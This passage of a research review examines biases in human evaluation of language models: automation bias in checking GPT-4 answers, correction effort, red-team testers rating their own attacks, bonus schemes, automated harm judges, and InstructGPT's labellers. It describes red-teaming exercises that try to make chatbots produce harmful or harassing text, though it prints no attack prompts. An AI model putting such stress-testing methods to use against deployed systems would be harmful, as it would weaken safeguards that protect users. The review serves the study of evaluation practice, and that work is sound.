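The control group scored about as well as they would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, whereas it would have been about 6 if each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right. They must therefore have tended to get the same questions right and wrong.

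Some questions may have been easy or hard for everyone, but the scores of the ten people without AI varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than 98% of those participants. The comparison is only suggestive because this group was tiny and the researchers recruited it separately.

### Surer of right and wrong answers

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research. The second increase occurred in both groups, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

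Recchia and colleagues show the size of that second increase only in charts, but one can calculate the change over the whole procedure from their other results. People in the control group could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well. Their log-odds moved towards GPT-4's answer by about 1.98 when it was right and 1.26 when it was wrong, so someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one.

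Someone can reason correctly and still become surer of a wrong answer. Suppose they think an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that their research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing against the answer, they should raise their confidence to about 81%. If they find an error, their confidence should drop to zero. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence should fall from 75% to about 57%.

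The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to what they found. Alternatively, the web pages they found may have been misleading. GPT-4 learned from a great deal of online text, so it may give wrong answers to the same questions on which web pages mislead people. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so a few such questions could have a large effect on the average.

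The instructions may also have contributed. The first 67 participants had to use the full 20 minutes, and those who reached a conclusion early had to spend the remaining time checking specific claims in GPT-4's answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking them could make the answer look better than it was. The other 39 participants could stop early and earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. They still became more confident in the wrong answers, so neither the instruction to keep checking nor a lack of reward for accuracy can fully explain the result.

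### What happened during the research

One possible explanation is deference, since someone who knows nothing about surgery may sensibly trust a model that is usually right. Deference explains why confidence rose when people read GPT-4's answer. It is less obvious why confidence would rise again after they researched the question, since they learned nothing new about how reliable GPT-4 was in general. People may have deferred only after failing to settle the question themselves. One participant who could not resolve a legal question wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

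Recchia and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation, meaning the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" a wrong answer and concluded that it was correct. That would be reasonable if the research was likely to expose a mistake, but people who don't know the subject may overlook one as they read.

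A preliminary experiment gives this explanation some support. Researchers had 192 people discuss four questions each with GPT-3.5, an older model. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the model's answer than the others (1.07 versus 1.60 in log-odds), and an exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate when the model was wrong. However, they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were less well calibrated. This was because the model was right three-quarters of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right.

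Effort justification could also play a part. After 20 minutes of reading about hearsay, a participant may not want to admit that it didn't help, and so may report more confidence than she has grounds for. But finding a mistake in GPT-4's answer would justify the time at least as well as confirming it, so this motive would favour the model only if she was already leaning towards its answer.

The three ratings show that something raised confidence between reading the answer and finishing the research, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. It did not vary people's effort while keeping the information they received the same. A researcher could do that by having two groups read the same web pages, with one group using a much slower website, though that group would also have more time to think.

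The screen recordings might also help, because participants were told to move the slider whenever they learned something that made them substantially more or less sure. If confidence jumped when participants found a page that agreed with GPT-4, that would suggest confirmation bias. If it rose only when time ran out, deference or effort justification would be more likely.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution in the AAAI conference version of their paper that the bias may not appear when answers are easier to evaluate, for instance because the judges are experts.

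### Longer conversations and worse answers

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than they or the model did alone. They suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little sign that longer questioning had helped.

On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A person and a model can outscore either one alone this way, even if the person never spots a mistake by the model. The advantage would disappear once the model could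 correctly answer every question the person could.

People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the reanalysis does not show that long conversations made them less accurate. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy.

### When disagreeing means more typing

The freelancers could move the slider in either direction with equal ease. But in many labelling jobs, rejecting an answer takes more work than accepting it, because the labeller has to replace a rejected answer with a better one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this extra work affects people's judgments.

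The researchers recruited 2,784 American crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Everyone had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The pay was a fixed £1.95, so the extra typing lowered their hourly wage.

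People who had to type a value made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). When the researchers controlled for differences such as age and time spent, accuracy no longer differed significantly, but the drop in corrections remained. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) mention the missed errors but not the drop in mistaken corrections, which makes the extra step sound more harmful than it was.

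The paper shows the sizes of these other changes only in charts, but the reported accuracy constrains them. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. If typing raised the share of errors people missed by 3 percentage points, for example, it must have lowered the share of right figures they rejected by about 9 points to produce the reported accuracy.

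People seem to have become less willing to object to anything, which resembles leniency. One reason is that objecting less saves effort, but having to supply a correct value may also have made some people check their objections. An annotator who suspects that 533 is wrong, but finds only 533 when she looks for the right number, has a good reason to change her mind.

Typing probably had little to do with many of the errors people missed. They caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or invented value and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

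### Attitudes and first impressions

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes made fewer corrections, missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues report that attitude predicted performance better than demographics, although age, sex and ethnicity were also related to some of the results.

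Sceptics did well partly because the supposed AI made so many errors. Suppose a sceptic misses 20% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while a more trusting annotator misses 35% and wrongly rejects 10%. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the trusting annotator 76%. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 80% of the time, but the trusting annotator would be right 89%. So a developer who recruited only sceptics might get less accurate labels for a good model.

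The researchers also gave some people three correct figures first and others three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. People may have judged each table afresh, or three examples may have been too few to change their view of AI. The researchers do not describe giving any feedback during the task, so someone who missed the early errors would have had no reason to trust the AI less.

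A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that annotators were already doing their best.

### Work already done and work still to come

A rater can give a favourable rating because the effort she has already spent changed her opinion, or because disagreeing would take more work, even if her opinion stays the same. Only a rating given after the work is done could reflect effort justification. Recchia and colleagues' final ratings came after the research, though they may have other causes. Beck and colleagues' annotators could avoid work by accepting a figure.

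Suppose a labelling form asks for a written explanation only when a score is below 3. A labeller who thinks an answer deserves a 2 may give it a 3 to save time. A red-team form that requires a report only for harmful outputs gives testers a similar reason to call an output harmless.

The two kinds of effort can also have opposite effects. In one experiment, people who drew boxes around missed faces came to trust the system less, but annotators objected less often when they would have to type a correction. A labeller who has to fix every answer she rejects might therefore approve too many answers while her opinion of the system gets worse.

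A developer could test whether the extra work affects what raters report by asking some of them for their opinion with no follow-up task. If those raters reject more of the same outputs, the follow-up task is discouraging the others from objecting. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones. A developer could also make the two choices equally laborious, for instance by requiring raters to type the value from the table even when they agree with the AI.

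These changes would not help a rater who has spent 20 minutes checking an answer and now believes it. She might do better if she researched the question before seeing the model's answer. The ten people who worked without AI were no more accurate on average than those who saw GPT-4's answers, but they probably made more varied mistakes. If so, a majority vote among them could remove some of the mistakes, while a vote among people who had all followed GPT-4 would mostly repeat its errors.

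## Red-team members who score their own attempts

Red-team members succeed when the model produces a bad output, so those who overvalue their work will tend to count doubtful replies as successful attacks. Labellers who overvalue their work will instead score outputs too highly.

Some testers work for the company that built the model. Someone who has spent months teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests has a reason to rate a borderline reply as harmless, but she may also be proud of beating her own safeguards, which would give her a reason to rate it as harmful. If the two motives shifted her ratings equally in opposite directions, her scores would match an outsider's even though both biases affected them.

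The two main explanations for why people overvalue their own work differ on how a tester would score her failed attacks. If people convince themselves that wasted effort was worthwhile, she should score those attacks especially generously. If people overvalue only work that succeeds, as the Lego builders in Norton and colleagues' study did, she should overrate her successful attacks but still score the failed ones as failures.

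### A rating after every attack

The largest body of self-ratings described here comes from Anthropic's exercise. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 testers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The Upwork testers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk testers by the set. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, then the minimum wage in California.

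Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short description of how she planned to attack. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At the end, she rated her success at making the assistant "say something bad" from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful").

The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and testers reported success in about 35% of attempts. They were evidently willing to admit failure, which fits the second prediction a little better than the first. But a tester would find it hard to claim success when the assistant has refused everything. The distribution also doesn't show how many of the 4s were accurate.

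The testers may have had little effort to justify. Ganguli and colleagues report that the testers enjoyed the task, and that some finished quickly by making many near-identical attempts. Someone who spent a few pleasant minutes on an attack loses little by admitting that it failed. However, the testers also felt that they were helping to make AI less harmful, which gave them a reason to want to find harm.

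### Three reviewers for each transcript

Ganguli and colleagues then checked whether other people agreed with the testers' ratings. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on a model only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 500 on a model trained with RLHF. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated the tester's success on the same scale. All the reviewers came from Upwork and earned at least $20 an hour.

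The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce.

| Raters | Rating | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
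| Tester and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

If 35% of attempts count as successes, two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), so a kappa of 0.49 would mean that raters agree on about 77% of attempts. Kappa is lower for the full scale partly because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 0 and 4. Ganguli and colleagues describe the overall agreement as poor to fair.

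Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when the tester's ratings were excluded. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the tester. If both figures are averages over pairs, the tester's pairs must average about 0.43. This rough calculation suggests that reviewers agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with the tester who had made the attack.

The tester's effort might explain the gap, but so might her knowledge of what she was trying to do. The reviewers also shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples, so they may have developed a common standard that the testers never learned.

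Kappa can't show whether the testers were too generous, because it ignores the direction of a disagreement. Suppose a tester and a reviewer each judge 100 attempts and agree that 30 succeeded:

| Tester's successes | Reviewer's successes | Disagreements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 35 | 35 | 10 | 0.78 |

In the first row, the tester counts ten extra successes, which inflates the success rate by a third. In the second, the tester and reviewer each count five successes that the other rejects, so their success rates match. Distinguishing these cases requires the average ratings that testers and reviewers gave the same transcripts, but Ganguli and colleagues report only how well the two groups agreed.

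### Self-ratings and the harmlessness score

Ganguli and colleagues also measured success with a harmlessness score from the reward model. When testers rated their attempts as more successful, the assistant's worst reply tended to have a lower harmlessness score, though the scores varied widely at every self-rating. This only weakly supports the self-ratings, because the reward model learned what counts as harmful from the testers' own choices.

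A tester's wish to succeed is less likely to bias her choice between two replies from the same model than to bias her self-ratings, because a general readiness to see harm affects her view of both replies equally. Her wish to succeed could still bias the choice if she picked the reply that fit her written plan over one that was worse in some other way.

Measured by the harmlessness score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the self-ratings showed no clear trend with size.

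Testers who faced a well-behaved model may have lowered their standards and counted smaller lapses as successes, which would have hidden a real improvement. But the researchers had trained the RLHF models to do well on the harmlessness score, so the score may have exaggerated the improvement instead. Reviewers might have shown which happened by comparing attacks on small and large models, but they saw only attacks on the largest models.

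Differences between testers could also have distorted the comparisons between models. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed the results with a separate baseline for each tester and found that their main conclusions held. This accounts for a tester who rates every attempt generously, but it can't correct the overall success rate of 35%, because if all the testers exaggerate, all the baselines are too high.

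### What the published data could show

Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks, so other researchers can check whether testers' effort affected their ratings. Each record includes the transcript, the tester's rating, the harmlessness score, the type and size of the model, and an anonymous number for the tester. Researchers could compare conversations with the same harmlessness score to see whether testers rated the longer ones as more successful. Ganguli and colleagues do not report this comparison.

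A comparison of long and short conversations would be hard to interpret, because testers decided when to stop. One tester might stop as soon as she succeeds, which would make the long conversations mostly failures, while another might keep going because the attack is working. The harmlessness score also describes only the assistant's worst reply. A long conversation gives the assistant more chances to give a bad reply, so two conversations with the same score may not be equally harmful.

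The effect of experience is even harder to study. Researchers can count each tester's attacks, but the listed fields don't include their order, so researchers can't compare a tester's first attack with the fiftieth or see whether the tester's standard changed after reading more harmful text. Prolific testers may also be better at the job, in which case their higher ratings would be accurate. The published data include the reviewers' topic labels, but the reviewers' ratings of success are not among the listed fields.

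A cleaner test would have pairs of testers rate their own transcripts and each other's, as the Lego builders bid on their own sets and their partners'. If each tester gave her own attack a 3 and her partner's a 2, differences in leniency or attack quality couldn't explain why both rated their own higher, so the extra point would have to come from having made the attack. It could still reflect each tester knowing what she intended rather than how hard she had worked.

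### Judges who did not make the attack

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, took the final judgement away from the tester. These researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 225 people conduct 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot break a particular rule. The tester first recorded whether she thought the chatbot had broken it. Two annotators then judged the conversation on a four-step scale and explained their ratings in writing:

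1. Definitely broke the rule
2. Probably broke the rule
3. Probably didn't break the rule
4. Definitely didn't break the rule

If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third annotator, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. After reading the explanations, they judged that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just taking a side.

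The arbitrator doesn't see every disagreement. If one annotator chooses "probably broke" and the other "probably didn't", their answers are opposite but only one step apart on the scale, so nobody arbitrates. Arbitration also doesn't help when both annotators make the same mistake.

Even so, agreement was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.50 for the full scale. Some annotators disagreed about what the rule meant, such as whether a story containing a harmful stereotype promotes it. Others thought the attacker was to blame if she had pushed the chatbot into a bad reply. A tester who wants credit for her attack has a reason to reject that view.

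Weidinger and colleagues also chose annotators for what they knew. Medical professionals judged conversations on medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group normally judged it, because the researchers regarded lived experience as a form of expertise. They also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison:

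| Rule | Members of the targeted group who saw a violation | Outsiders who saw a violation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives the combined figure for outsiders as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. Both kinds of annotator rated only 17% of these conversations, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may have missed. If so, group members reported more violations because they were better at detecting them, not because they were biased.

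The annotators had no stake in the attacks they rated, since nobody saw the same conversation twice. But most of them had also attacked the chatbot themselves. Of the project's 313 participants, 225 attacked the chatbot and 286 annotated at least once, so at least 198 did both. Attacking a chatbot may lead people to judge others' attacks as a tester would, even if they gain nothing when those attacks succeed.

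The testers recorded their own verdicts before the annotators saw the conversations, so the researchers could have compared the testers' verdicts with the annotators', but they report no such comparison. Testers from the targeted group carried out about half the attacks on demographic groups. Those attacks would allow the fairest comparison, because the tester and the annotators would have similar backgrounds.

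Using separate judges is expensive because annotation takes about as long as the attacks. The participants spent 1,614 hours on attacks and 1,622 on annotation, or nearly 12 minutes per conversation on each task. Weidinger and colleagues paid them for their time, which gave them no reason to rush or to claim success. The specialists whom Ganguli and colleagues consulted also recommended paying for time, but because quotas cause stress.

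### Paying for results

A developer could instead pay testers more when their attacks succeed. Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, describes two experiments on such bonuses, with 521 and 554 Americans. Each participant had three chats with a small, weakly safeguarded language model, trying to make it produce harassing text. A classifier scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and participants saw the score immediately.

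The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus groups. One group's bonus depended only on the harassment score. The other group's depended on that score multiplied by novelty, a measure of how much a reply differed from those that others in the group had already obtained. The novelty bonus was meant to stop testers from finding the same fault repeatedly.

The second kind of bonus also changed how much people could earn. In the first experiment, novelty ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn no more than the other group for the same harassment score. In the second, it ranged from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much for the same score. The harassment scores below are for the reply in each chat that best combined harassment and novelty.

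| Experiment | Bonus depended on | Average harassment score | Words typed per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Harassment | 0.222 | 130 |
| First | Harassment × novelty | 0.160 | 111 |
| Second | Harassment | 0.241 | 136 |
| Second | Harassment × novelty | 0.187 | 150 |

The replies the novelty group obtained were less harassing in both experiments and not significantly more novel. In the first experiment, its members could earn less and, as one might expect, typed less than the others. In the second, they could earn more and typed about as much as the others. Higher pay seems to have increased how much they typed without making their attacks more successful.

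The evidence on typing is weaker than it looks because the significance tests treat each person's three chats as if they came from three different people. Walter also calls the novelty group's disadvantage on the combined score significant in both experiments, but the two-sided p-value in the second experiment is 0.074.

In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an earlier draft about the same experiments, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) found that the novelty group achieved a higher combined score per euro of bonus in the first experiment and a lower one in the second. They note that the first result is partly due to the payment formula, which made that group cheaper by design.

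None of this shows whether hard-working testers overrate their attacks, because the participants did not rate their own attacks. The classifier's output determined both the result and the bonus. If a developer paid the same bonus for self-rated success, testers would have a reason to exaggerate even if their effort had not changed their opinion of the attacks.

Even if paying a tester well reduces her need to justify her effort, a large bonus for each success she reports would give her more reason to report successes.

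### When a machine decides what counts

Scoring attacks with a classifier avoids the bias that comes from justifying one's own effort, but classifiers make other errors. Walter used OpenAI's moderation tool, which did badly when Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges. It missed 35 of the 48 replies that the human annotator counted as successful attacks and flagged 45 that the annotator did not. Many of the misses were misinformation, for which the tool has no category. Walter used it only to detect harassment, which it does cover, so it may have worked better in his experiments.

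Most published red-teaming results now rely on automated judges. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 39 used classifiers as judges, 35 used language models, and only 13 used human annotators. Some papers used several methods. Sixty-six papers reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. The human annotator found similar success rates for the two Llama models, but OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. This was mainly because it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, apparently for mentioning weapons. Another classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 because it missed most of the successful attacks on Llama 3, though this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

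The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, and disagreed on the other 112. Counting none of the disputed replies as successes gives a success rate of 1.0%, and counting all of them gives 11.7%. A tester with a stake in the result could therefore raise the rate considerably without claiming a success that all eight judges would reject.

She might also count more successes because she is answering a different question. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model complied with a request and whether its output could cause harm. Their annotator's written rule combined the two. Responses to requests about weapons or hacking counted if they gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could cause harm, so an obvious joke did not count.

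A tester who has spent ten minutes trying to get an answer may feel that she has succeeded as soon as the model gives one. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether some of their testers had the expertise to evaluate the technical answers they obtained. If a tester without that expertise gives a useless answer a 4 and a chemist gives it a 0, the tester may have judged only whether the model complied, and her effort may not have affected her rating.

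## Labellers who supplied training data, and specialist raters

Some labellers write example answers for a language model to imitate, and later judge the model that learned from them. They may like its answers because the answers are good, or only because they resemble their own. Researchers can check by also asking held-out labellers, who supplied none of the training data, to judge the model. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, one of the first general-purpose models it trained with RLHF. The held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the labellers who had supplied training data.

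### How OpenAI chose its labellers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, for which the researchers wanted a score of about 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The cut-offs were loose and the final choice was partly subjective.

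The successful candidates had shown before they started that they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The researchers then continued to shape their standards through an onboarding process, detailed instructions and a shared chat room where the labellers asked them questions.

The labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The labellers also ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise choices. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the imitation model further, which produced InstructGPT.

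The held-out labellers came from the same two companies. They supplied no training data and did not take the screening test.

### What the two groups preferred

Both groups compared outputs from several models with outputs from the largest imitation model. Ouyang and colleagues show the win rates only in charts, but they report that held-out labellers had similar preferences and ranked every InstructGPT model far above GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also describes the two groups' rates as about the same. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples.

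The researchers also measured how well labellers agreed and how well a reward model could predict their choices:

| Measure | Labellers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often two labellers agreed | Training labellers | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| How often two labellers agreed | Held-out labellers | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| How often the reward model predicted the choice | Training labellers whose data it had learned from | 72.4% ± 0.4 |
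| How often the reward model predicted the choice | Training labellers whose data it had not seen | 69.6% ± 0.9 |

Surprisingly, the unscreened labellers agreed with one another more, perhaps because they had easier comparisons. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of imitation models, which are probably harder to tell apart than an output of InstructGPT and one of GPT-3. Agreement within each group doesn't show that the two groups agreed with each other.

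To test the reward model, the researchers split the training labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on unfamiliar labellers than on familiar ones (an appendix swaps the two results, apparently by mistake). Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost about an eighth of its advantage over guessing, so it had learned a little about the tastes of particular people.

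No model can predict every choice when labellers disagree, so an accuracy of 70% is better than it sounds. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always picked the more popular output would match a labeller's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure would be 73% if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

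All five groups had passed the same screening test and used the same chat room. If the whole team had come to prefer, say, answers with a friendly opening line, the reward model would have predicted that preference equally well in the group left out of its training. The five-group test could therefore detect personal tastes, but only the separate held-out labellers could reveal tastes the whole team shared.

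### Had the model fitted its own labellers' tastes?

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models aren't "simply overfitting" to the training labellers' preferences, which seems right. If those labellers had liked InstructGPT mainly because it wrote as they did, labellers who had supplied no training data should have liked it much less, and they didn't.

However, the test could easily have missed a smaller effect. Suppose that training labellers choose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and that an investment effect accounts for 0.4 of this preference in log-odds. Held-out labellers would then choose InstructGPT about 79% of the time, and the gap might be visible in a chart. If the investment effect were 0.2, they would choose it 82% of the time, and a three-point margin of error could hide the difference.

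OpenAI did not randomly assign labellers to the training and held-out groups, and it screened only the training labellers. If the screening had selected harsher judges and the work of supplying data had made them fonder of the model, the two effects might have cancelled out. But because the held-out labellers were unscreened, their ratings showed that InstructGPT appealed to people whom OpenAI hadn't chosen for agreeing with its researchers.

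The choice of opponent matters too, because a bias towards both models in a comparison cancels out. The imitation model was trained directly on the labellers' own answers, so labellers who like their own style might favour it as much as InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned nothing from the labellers, so an investment effect should be clearest when GPT-3 is compared with the imitation model. GPT-3 should then win less often among training labellers than among held-out ones. The charts include this comparison, but one can't measure a small difference without the numbers behind them.

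The labellers' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first while producing training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Labellers who had spent months rewarding helpful answers may have found the habit hard to drop. Held-out labellers had not formed that habit on this project, so the two groups' ratings could differ even if nobody had grown fond of the model.

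Instructions can also lead labellers to prefer the same kinds of answer. InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. It replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If held-out labellers read the same advice, they would tend to reward the same hedging, and comparing them with the training labellers would not show that the model had learned to hedge from the instructions.

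An anonymous survey also gives some reason to expect little effort justification in this team. Of the 19 labellers who answered, 18 found the task enjoyable and 17 thought the pay was fair, so they seem to have had little hardship to justify. But the survey was voluntary, and people who had convinced themselves that tedious work was worthwhile might have given the same answers.

### Later tests on unfamiliar preferences

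*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing whether reward models work beyond their training data. New comparisons from the same dataset show whether a reward model has learned that dataset's preferences. Comparisons from other datasets, with different prompts, response styles and labelling procedures, show whether what it learned is useful elsewhere. OpenAI's five-group test was the easier kind, because the same project produced all the data.

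Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward models could rank responses to suit users with different preferences. The best one picked the right response from a set only 49.27% of the time. This suggests that reward models struggle with less common preferences. The benchmark doesn't measure investment effects, because it varies what users want rather than whether they have worked on the model.

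Developers often merge their labellers' choices, which makes such tests harder. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) states that existing methods assume shared preferences and combine people's choices by majority vote or a similar procedure. It gives InstructGPT as an example, but only one labeller judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so there were usually no choices to combine. However a developer pools the data, researchers need to know who made each choice to check whether a reward model predicts its own labellers' choices better than other people's.

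Researchers may also keep their automated judges separate from the training data but not their human ones. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on image generation, used one automated score to build its training data and different ones to test the results, so that a model couldn't do well just by exploiting the score used to train it. But one of the paper's authors did the human evaluation, comparing images for 30 prompts. An author has a more obvious stake in the result than a paid labeller. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so we can't tell whether that stake affected the choices.

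### Three practice texts

OpenAI intended its screening and onboarding to produce better judges, not just judges who agreed with OpenAI. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a few minutes of training could help people tell machine-written text from human writing. This task has right answers, so it can show whether training improves people's judgement or merely changes it.

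In one test, 780 untrained crowdworkers each judged whether five stories, news articles or recipes were written by a person or a language model. Those given text from GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, while accuracy with the newer GPT-3 was 49.9%, no better than guessing.

Another 1,170 people then did the GPT-3 task after one of three short lessons. Some read advice, such as to look for repetition and not to rely on grammar. Some practised on three texts and saw the right answer, with an explanation, after each one. Others practised on three pairs, each containing a human text and a machine text with the same opening. The last two columns below are averages across the three kinds of text:

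| Training | Correct | Judged the text human | Said "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Written advice | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Practice on single texts | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Practice on pairs | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only practice on single texts significantly improved accuracy, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. This practice raised the share of "definitely" answers by 14 percentage points but accuracy by only 5. A labelling project's manager might easily mistake that confidence for skill.

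The training also made people more likely to suspect that a text was machine-written. Estimates from the published averages suggest that people who had practised on single texts correctly identified about 50% of the machine texts, compared with 36% for people with no training, and mistook about 39% of the human texts for machine texts, compared with 35%. If the practice had only made them more suspicious, both figures should have risen by about the same amount. Correct identifications rose much more, so the practice seems to have taught them something about telling the two kinds of text apart.

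It also changed what they paid attention to. In samples of their written reasons, comments about content rose from 25% to 50% of the total, and comments about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. A shift like this can change pairwise choices as well as scores.

Clark and colleagues recruited the trained workers separately from the untrained ones, so differences between the two crowds may have contributed to these results. The trained workers still agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, which suggests they had not learned a common way of judging.

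### People who use chatbots every day

Regular use of language models may teach people more than a short lesson does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to say whether articles came from a person or an AI. Each set of articles contained 30 written by people and 30 written by an AI with the same titles and subtitles. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first set.

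Four freelancers who did not use language models, or did not use them for writing, identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. Another freelancer, who edited AI text every day, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Together, the five frequent users identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

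These five then judged four more sets, including articles by other models and articles that the researchers had altered to escape detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Individuals were less reliable. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none once the researchers had instructed the model to write more like a human. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, labelled 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the set that included Claude's writing.

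The difference in the first set is too large to dismiss as luck, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI more or less. People who edit for a living may have been unusually attentive readers before they used a chatbot. With only nine people, four of them recruited because they resembled the first high scorer, we can't separate experience from talent.

If experience does teach people to recognise AI writing, it creates a problem for studies that hide which system wrote each output. The freelancer who struggled with Claude relied heavily on words that AI overuses, and Russell and colleagues suggest that this person didn't know which words Claude favours. A labeller who has spent months correcting one chatbot, however, may learn its habits and recognise its answers without a name on them. Hiding the name would then protect that labeller's ratings from bias less well than a newcomer's.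 Russell and colleagues only asked people to tell AI writing from human writing, so they did not test whether raters can identify a particular model.

### Trained writers and general readers

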